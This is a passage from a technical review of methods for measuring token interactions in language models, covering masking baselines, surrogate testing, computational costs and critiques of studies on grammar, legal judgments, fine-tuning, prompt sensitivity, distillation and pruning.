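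A more thorough remedy is to train the model on masked texts. When Hase and colleagues did this, accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between masks nearly disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. This is the best option for someone building a classifier anyway. It doesn't solve the problem for an existing model, because the explanation would describe the retrained model instead.

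### Averaging over replacements

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, avoid a special mask altogether. They replace tokens with draws from a reference distribution, such as words from other texts in a dataset. Their generalized Wick product decomposition (GWPD) writes the output as a sum of terms for groups of inputs. For two inputs, the interaction is

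(output for the original pair) − (average with the second replaced) − (average with the first replaced) + 2 · (average with both replaced independently) − (average with both replaced jointly)

"Jointly" means both replacements come from the same reference text. If the only possible replacement is [MASK], the last two terms combine into one v(none), and the formula gives the Möbius coefficient.

Consider four versions of the earlier sentence, with made-up outputs:

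| Text | Output |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 1 |
| Her acting always fails to impress | −1 |
| Her acting never manages to impress | −1 |
| Her acting always manages to impress | 1 |

If all four versions are equally common in the reference texts, every average is 0. The interaction between "never" and "fails" is then 1, and neither word has an effect of its own. With masks, the Möbius coefficients were −1 for each word and 3 for the pair. If the reference texts instead contain only the first and last versions, equally often, the average with joint replacement becomes 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 0. The output is 1 for all of these texts, so the original phrase's output is not unusual.

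The companion decomposition, GCPD, describes the average interaction over a whole dataset instead of one text. For two inputs, its interaction term is the average output when they are drawn jointly minus the average when they are drawn independently. This term is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. If the function is the product of the two inputs, the term is their covariance.

Both decompositions make the baseline explicit, which is an advantage, but independent draws can produce unnatural text. In the second case, the formula needs the output for "always fails", which never occurs in the reference texts, and a long review with half its words drawn from other reviews would be close to nonsense. The work is purely mathematical and includes no tests on language models. In an accompanying post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris say interactions between two inputs are easy to compute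 but expect high-order interactions to be slow with their code. GCPD has one term for every way to divide the inputs into blocks, so it has 5 terms for three inputs and 115,975 for ten. Each average also takes many forward passes.

Replacements can be limited to words that fit the kept ones. Sarpong and Commey call this the conditional value function and note that it agrees with independent replacement only if the features are independent, which words are not. This keeps the text natural, but if "never" is nearly always followed by "fails" in the reference texts, keeping "never" nearly always restores "fails". "Never" can then get a score even if the model ignores it.

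### R² rarely tests anything close to the original

The usual test of a surrogate is its R² on random masks that keep each token with probability 1/2. For a text of 100 tokens, about 96% of these masks keep between 40 and 60. The chance that a mask keeps 90 or more is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so even 10,000 test masks will almost certainly not include one that leaves the text close to the original. A high R² on this test shows that the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on texts with about half their tokens masked.

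The removal tests of Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues examine the other end, since they mask only a few tokens of the original text. The two kinds of test can disagree completely. Take the earlier example of an answer that needs ten facts together, and add an unrelated word A. The output is 1 if A is present, plus 5 if all ten facts are present. Two additive surrogates then give very different results:

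| | Fitted to random masks | Fitted near the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.005, plus 1 if A is kept | 6, minus 1 if A is masked, minus 5 for each masked fact |
| R² on random masks | 0.91 | about −1,700 |
| First token to remove | A | any of the facts |
| Actual change in output | 17% | 83% |

The first surrogate misses the rule that accounts for most of the output on the actual text, because random masks almost never keep all ten facts. The second exactly predicts the effect of removing any single token, but it fails on random masks because it subtracts 5 again for each additional missing fact.

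Butler and colleagues leave SHAP out of their comparison because its R² can fall below 0, yet SHAP did as well as SLALOM or better in the deletion test of Leemann and colleagues. These results don't contradict each other, because Shapley values put more weight than R² does on nearly full and nearly empty texts. A better report would give the error separately for texts with, say, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of their tokens missing.

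The removal score divides the change in output by the output for the full text, so adding a constant to every output changes the score even though it doesn't change any interaction. If removing a word lowers a logit from 2 to 1, the score is 50%. With 10 added to every output, the logit would fall from 12 to 11, and the score would be about 8%.

A method can also do well on a removal test without a good surrogate, because it only has to find influential tokens, not predict the model's output on other masked texts. Hase and colleagues limited several methods to the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. Their sufficiency test keeps only a few selected tokens and checks whether the model stays confident in its prediction. On this test, trying random selections and keeping the best one beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points.

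The scores also depend on how the model handles masks. When Hase and colleagues trained models on masked texts, random search scored up to 24.16 points lower on comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence when the selected tokens are removed. Random search had scored higher on models without this training partly because it found masked inputs that confused them.

### Agreement with people

Human labels measure whether an explanation looks right to people (plausibility), not whether it matches what the model does (faithfulness). Leemann and colleagues tested SLALOM on restaurant reviews in which people had marked the words relevant to the rating. Its importance scores separated marked from unmarked words with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.724 (0.5 is chance) across three models.

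This number would be hard to interpret even if it were much higher. If a classifier relied on a restaurant's name because that restaurant usually gets good reviews, a faithful method would give the name a high score and lose points for it. A method that highlighted adjectives without using the model at all might do better. The HotpotQA labels have the same weakness, since a language model may answer from memory without using the marked sentences. Labels are more useful when an experiment shows that the model needs the marked text, for instance because it answers wrongly without it.

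The clearest way to test a method's faithfulness is to apply it to a model whose interactions the researcher already knows. Leemann and colleagues came close when they trained transformers on data from a known SLALOM and recovered its scores. Such a test shows that a method can find one kind of structure, but a real language model may have a different kind.

### Would a second fit find the same groups?

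Most of these methods involve chance because they choose masked inputs at random. The AND-OR method's results can instead depend on its starting values, and two fits of one BERT model shared at most 21% of their top interactions.

For Fourier surrogates, R² limits how much two fits can differ. The squared errors in the coefficients add up to the average squared error in the outputs, so a surrogate with an R² of 0.9 over all masks cannot omit a group that accounts for more than 10% of the variation. Two such surrogates can differ by at most 40% of the variation, and by about 20% if their errors are unrelated.

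The guarantee weakens quickly on harder tasks. SPEX had an average R² of 0.57 on HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences. At that R², it could still have missed a group that accounts for up to 43% of the variation. Converting Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients can also increase errors, so a list of top Möbius interactions may be less stable than the Fourier list it came from.

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which six attribution methods explained the same predictions on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Methods can disagree even if each is perfectly repeatable, because they define importance differently. To measure repeatability, one can fit the same method several times with fresh masks and count how often each group appears. This multiplies the computation by the number of fits, but it is the most direct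 way to find out which interactions to trust.

### The cost of explaining one text of 100 units

The table compares the main methods on one input of 100 distinct units. The pass counts cover computing the scores but not testing them.

| Method | Forward passes | Loss | Solver | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all groups up to order 3 | at least 166,750 | weighted squared error | linear system | consistent without a penalty | larger groups matter little |
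| SHAP-IQ | any number | none | weighted average of outputs | unbiased and consistent | enough passes to reduce the noise |
| Archipelago | 10,102 | none | direct calculation | exact for its two contexts | two contexts reveal every interacting pair |
| Exact AND-OR | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ | sum of absolute weights | gradient descent | reaches the lowest loss with shrinking steps, but the weights are not unique | few AND and OR terms |
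| SPEX (b = 8, t = 5) | about 25,500 | none for the whole procedure | decoding and subtraction | for single bins only | few large Fourier coefficients, small groups |
| ProxySPEX (α = 8) | about 5,300 | squared error | boosted trees | training loss never rises | large interactions have large subsets |
| SLALOM, minimal recovery | 199 | none | direct formula | exact if the model is a SLALOM | output is a softmax-weighted average |

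With a LASSO penalty, the regression can use fewer passes than the table shows. The SPEX figure comes from its approximate formula, and the exact upper bound is 31,488. SLALOM's figure of 199 is the least realistic in the table, because the minimal procedure is unstable and Leemann and colleagues use 5,000 samples in practice.

To convert passes into time, we can use a measurement that Butler and colleagues published in 2025. On one H100 processor, Llama-3.1-8B took about 1.7 seconds to answer 120 multiple-choice history questions in batches of 50, or about 14 milliseconds per question. If a masked text takes as long as one of these questions, the times are:

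| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Rough estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 75 seconds | 11 minutes |
| SPEX | 6 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Regression up to order 3 | 39 minutes | 6 hours |
| Exact AND-OR | 6 × 10²⁰ years | 5 × 10²¹ years |

The last column assumes that hardware throughput is the same and that computation is proportional to the number of parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model usually needs more than one such processor, so the real times depend on the setup. The table also leaves out fitting time. The cross-validation in ProxySPEX requires 90 fits, which could take longer than the forward passes for the smaller model.

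For a commercial model, the cost depends on the number of tokens. If every masked text has 500 tokens, ProxySPEX sends about 2.7 million tokens, SPEX 12.8 million and the regression 83 million. At $1 per million input tokens, one explanation would cost about $2.70, $12.80 or $83, respectively.

Testing the surrogate requires more passes through the model. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 test masks for each text, which would take nearly twice as many passes as ProxySPEX needs for the explanation itself. Butler and colleagues use 1,000, which adds about a fifth to the passes needed for the explanation.

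## What fitted interactions have shown about language models

Researchers have used interaction scores to study how language models handle grammar, why they give wrong answers, and what training changes in them. Most of the models studied are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the newest are from 2025.

### Idioms, grammar and distance

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, tested whether words that belong together in a sentence also interact more strongly in a model. They used two early transformers, GPT-2 (2019) and BERT-base (2018). GPT-2 is autoregressive, which means that it predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT is a masked model and fills gaps using the words on both sides. The data were Wikipedia sentences, cut to at most 50 tokens. For each pair of tokens i and j, the score was

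‖p(all) − p(without i) − p(without j) + p(without both)‖ / ‖p(all)‖

where p lists the predicted probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary and ‖·‖ is the length of such a list. The researchers replaced missing tokens with the padding token.

They call this score a Shapley-Taylor interaction, but it is the discrete derivative in only one context, where all other tokens are present. The actual Shapley-Taylor index for pairs in a 50-token text gives that context only 0.08% of the weight. The results therefore describe joint effects in a nearly complete text. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish words that strengthen each other from words that repeat each other.

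In both models, interactions were weaker when the two tokens were farther apart and when the pair was farther from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant context as a bag of words, adding up the words' effects without combining the words. The scores alone don't establish this, because a distant word usually changes the prediction very little, so its interactions are small even if they make up its whole effect. Dividing the interaction scores by the size of the single-word effects would be a better test.

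The grammar test controls for distance in the text by comparing only pairs of words with the same spacing. For these pairs, the researchers correlated interaction strength with the number of links between the two words in the sentence's parse. All statistically significant correlations were negative, so words closer in the parse interacted more. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for pairs far apart in the text. The charts leave out correlations that were not significant, so the typical strength is hard to judge. But if grammar had no influence, about half of the significant correlations should have been positive.

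Singhvi and colleagues predicted that pairs of words would interact more strongly inside multiword expressions such as "break a leg", whose meaning does not follow from the separate words. This held for BERT at all distances, but for GPT-2 only when the two words were further apart and further from the predicted token.

Another experiment makes these scores harder to interpret. In English, German and Turkish, pieces of the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens did on average in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked language model. Word pieces often mean little separately, so they should interact strongly if the score measures how far a meaning departs from the sum of its parts. The researchers suggest that the model can guess a missing piece from the rest of the word. If so, the score also depends on how easily the model can guess masked tokens.

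The experiment compares one model of each type, GPT-2 and BERT. The two models also differ in training data and vocabulary, so the experiment cannot show that the training objective caused the difference.

### An altered trolley problem

In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one. Kang and colleagues changed the story in *SPEX* so that the trolley is heading away from the five, which leaves no good reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024, answered this version wrongly 92.1% of the time.

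SPEX, which recovers large Fourier coefficients from specially designed masks, found a strong interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, by Butler, Kang and colleagues, describes a test of this result that replaced words with synonyms. Single-word Shapley values had pointed to "trolley", but replacing it with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference. When all four words were replaced, the model almost stopped making the mistake.

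This is among the most convincing results in the literature because the interaction led to a prediction that was testable on natural text without masks. A likely explanation is that the four words together make the model recognise the famous puzzle and give its usual answer. However, replacing four words changes a text more than replacing two. Swapping four other words, or only "pulling" and "lever", would show whether this particular group matters. This is also only one prompt, so it does not show how often interactions can explain a model's mistakes.

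### Do legal judgments rest on the relevant words?

A model can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* describes an attempt to detect this in four models: Qwen2.5-14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and two models specialised in law, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B. For each task, the researchers took 100 cases from English or Chinese legal datasets. Two senior lawyers chose ten informative phrases per case, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. A forbidden phrase should not affect the judgment; an example is a description of what someone other than the defendant did.

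The researchers then fitted AND and OR terms by minimising the sum of their absolute weights. They counted an AND term as reliable if it contained a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. They counted an OR term as reliable in proportion to the share of its phrases that were relevant. By this measure, over half of the interaction strength was unreliable in both the legal and the general models.

In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe, bit him and slightly injured him. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie died. SaulLM correctly gave "Assault" as the verdict for Andy, but only 41.5% of the interaction strength was reliable, compared with 44.5% for BAI-Law. Four of the ten phrases were relevant, so weights scattered at random over single phrases would score 40% on average. Both models were barely better than chance on this measure, which could mean either that they used the wrong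 phrases or that the fitted weights were mostly noise.

For SaulLM, "with a shovel" had an AND weight of 0.93 and "death" had −1.04, although both phrases concern Bob. But a single phrase's AND weight mainly reflects texts in which the other phrases are masked, and a human reader who saw only "with a shovel" might also think an assault more likely. In the full text, the three forbidden effects that the researchers quote add up to 0.08, compared with 0.90 for the three relevant ones. Deleting Bob's actions from the complete case would be a more direct test.

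The researchers did run such a direct test on another case, in which Andy is the victim of a robbery. When the prompt described him as a judge, SaulLM answered "Robbery". The answer changed to "Not mentioned" when they made him "a volunteer" or "a programmer", but stayed "Robbery" for "a lawyer" and "a policeman". This is good evidence of a flaw in that case, and it doesn't depend on the interaction scores.

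They also found that interactions among a few phrases accounted for most of the strength, and took this as a challenge to the view that these models can carry out long chains of reasoning. The ten-phrase limit weakens that argument. If an interaction involves five phrases and only two of them can be masked, it appears in the results as a pair. The value function also leaves out the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Distill normally writes before answering, because it is the log-odds of the verdict immediately after the prompt.

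### Four comparisons before and after a change

Four studies from 2026 compare interactions before and after researchers change a model or its prompt. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* covers supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Qin and colleagues changed the prompt's wording. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) covers distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* covers pruning, the removal of some of a network's parameters.

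| Change | Models | Data | Maskable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B (2023), Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and 7B (2024), Gemma-3-4B (2025) | Reddit comments labelled by emotion, legal questions, general instructions | about 10 words |
| Prompt wording | 50 open models from 2023 to 2025, up to 72 billion parameters | multiple-choice questions, general instructions | all words of the question and options, 13 in one example |
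| Distillation | GPT-2 (2019), OPT (2022), LLaMA (2023) | general instructions | 13 words |
| Pruning | ResNet-56 and VGG-19, both image classifiers | CIFAR-10 photographs | image patches |

### Fine-tuning

The fine-tuning researchers extracted interactions at many points during training and classified them as removed, preserved or newly emerged. Most removals happened within the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, their positive and negative effects cancelled out, and almost none appeared in a second model. Later in training, many new interactions with similar properties emerged while the gap between training and test loss grew. The researchers conclude that the process briefly removes noise and then overfits, and that collecting large datasets for fine-tuning may bring little benefit.

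The training setup doesn't support the last point. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps used 64,000, more than one pass through the roughly 58,000 Reddit comments. Training continued for 30 passes, and overfitting is unsurprising after so much repetition. The models had also already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't cover the first round of fine-tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant.

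The sorting method could produce part of the contrast. An interaction counts as preserved only if it is large at every measurement, while one that is large just once, by chance, soon counts as removed. Preserved interactions would therefore look more reliable even if training changed nothing important. The comparison with a second model has a similar bias, because that model had already been fine-tuned on the same data. It could share the interactions needed for the new task but have lost others that both models had before fine-tuning. Comparing the two models before fine-tuning would show whether the removed interactions were specific to one model.

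The researchers also predicted the next token from the preserved interactions alone, which gave a lower loss than using only the removed ones. This is largely because the removed effects cancel out. If they add up to zero log-odds, they give the correct token a probability of 0.5 whatever the text is. The researchers suggest using interactions to decide when to stop training, but do not test this or any other way of using them to improve training.

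### Prompt wording

Qin and colleagues presented each multiple-choice question in five formats that differed only in details such as "Answer:" versus "ANSWER:". For a group whose weight is a in one format and b in another, they computed

|a − b| / [(|a| + |b|)/2]

and averaged this over groups that were large in at least one format. The result is 0 if the weight stays the same and 2 if it changes sign, even if both values are tiny.

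The average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. A weight that shrinks by a factor of 4.5 scores 1.27, so interactions were very unstable even in the model with the lowest average. When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign and at most 7% stayed similar. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models. It could also mean that the individual weights are a poor description of what the models do. The main evidence for their reading is that models with lower scores also gave more consistent answers, but this supports the average score, not the individual interactions behind it.

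They report that instruction tuning, larger size, examples in the prompt, and a dense architecture make interactions more stable. In a dense architecture, every parameter takes part in every computation, while a mixture of experts activates only some parts of the network for each token. In four comparisons between models with similar numbers of active parameters, the mixture scored 0.06 to 0.10 higher, which means its interactions were less stable. The effect of size is less regular. Scores fall steadily from 1.68 to 1.27 as the seven Qwen2.5 models get larger, but OLMo-7B scores 1.70 and the smaller OLMo-1B scores 1.63.

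The choice of mask may also affect these comparisons. Each missing word was replaced with an end-of-text token for Qwen3-4B and with an image-padding token for Qwen3-8B. This difference could explain why, among the instruction-tuned versions, the 8B model scored slightly higher than the 4B model (1.50 against 1.48), against the general trend. But the base versions' masks differed in the same way and their scores followed the trend, so the effect of the masks is unclear.

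The researchers repeated the analysis on longer instructions, mainly with Llama-2 models, selecting a few key words or phrases from each text, and reached the same conclusions. Paraphrased instructions also gave the same results. These findings show that the pattern is not limited to multiple-choice questions or small formatting changes, but not what would happen on long texts if every word could be masked.

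### Distillation

Wang and colleagues compared six distillation methods, using only AND interactions. The distilled students' interactions were more concentrated in a few large terms than those of the original small models. The students also shared modestly more of their largest interactions with the teacher. For the smallest GPT-2 student, the overlap between its top 10% of interactions and the teacher's rose from 20% to between 23% and 27%. Two random selections of this size would overlap by 10%.

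Interactions did not become sparser to the same degree in students fine-tuned on ordinary reference answers, and the researchers suggest that sparser interactions are unique to distillation. But one of the six distillation methods, SeqKD, is ordinary fine-tuning on answers written by the teacher, so the source of the answers may matter more than the type of training.

Most of the increase in sparsity came from complex interactions, defined here as those among at least five of the 13 words. Groups this large make up 87% of all possible groups. Students with sparser complex interactions also tended to write better answers, measured by overlap with reference answers. This correlation led Wang and colleagues to predict that penalising complex interactions during distillation would improve the student. They added this penalty to all six methods, and it raised the quality scores in most settings,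 including on three datasets that the students had not trained on.

Of the four studies, this one most clearly tests a prediction by changing the training itself. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because the penalty does not target complex interactions alone. To save computation, the method divides the words into two or three random blocks and treats each block as a single unit. One term of the penalty is the total effect of a block when the rest of the text is masked. That total includes the separate effects of the block's words, so even a purely additive model would be penalized. The improvement may therefore come from making the student less sensitive to masking in general. Testing a similar penalty on single-word effects would help separate the two explanations.

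### Pruning

The pruning researchers removed increasing shares of the parameters of two image classifiers, up to 50% for ResNet-56 and 99% for VGG-19. At first, the networks mainly lost interactions among four or more image patches, and accuracy barely changed. Accuracy dropped once the networks began to lose interactions among one to three patches, but the same damage could have caused both losses. The experiment used convolutional networks and photographs, so it provides only indirect evidence about language models.

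### Noise could produce the same pattern

In all four studies, interactions among few units were more stable or more widely shared than interactions among many. The researchers generally take this to mean that simple interactions contain general knowledge and complex ones are noise in the model, but the calculation itself amplifies noise.

Chen and colleagues proved that independent errors in the model's outputs cause larger errors in interactions among more units. For ten units, the error is 32 times as large as the error in a single output. If a change to the model or the prompt shifts each output slightly and irregularly, high-order interactions will change most, even if the model has no high-order patterns. Real shifts are probably correlated across similar masks and partly cancel, so the amplification should usually be smaller.

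Rounding also adds error. Qin and colleagues ran their models in 16-bit arithmetic, where numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart. If the logits lie in this range and their rounding errors are independent, an interaction of ten words has a standard error of about 0.14 from rounding alone.

Noise can also explain why fine-tuning, scale and examples in the prompt mostly stabilised low-order interactions in the prompt study. If the high-order weights were mainly noise, they would stay unstable in any model. A simple control would be to add random errors to an unchanged model's outputs, matched in size to the shifts that fine-tuning or a new prompt causes, and extract the interactions again. If the high-order interactions changed just as much, their instability would not be evidence about the model.

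But noise doesn't explain everything. Noise at a constant level would not produce many new interactions late in fine-tuning and few early on, or make a penalty improve a student's answers.

### Closely connected research groups

The studies of legal judgments, fine-tuning and pruning come from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Wen Shen of Tongji University, who wrote the paper on the sparsity theorem with Zhang and others, is a corresponding author of the other two, on prompts and distillation. The five studies share a framework and many assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure different things, and none repeats another's experiment.

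The results are only loosely consistent where they overlap. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not make interactions much sparser, while the fine-tuning researchers saw most of the removed interactions disappear early. Both could be true if Wang and colleagues' student models, which were trained for 10 to 20 passes, had already reached the later stage in which new interactions emerge. The higher stability of instruction-tuned models is harder to reconcile with the claim that long fine-tuning mainly adds unstable interactions, unless the models' developers stopped fine-tuning early or used much more varied data.

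Kang and colleagues, a separate group at Berkeley, provide a limited comparison. Their results also favour low-order interactions on short film reviews, but much less so on HotpotQA questions. The tendency toward low-order interactions therefore seems to depend on the task and the choice of units, rather than being a general property of language models.
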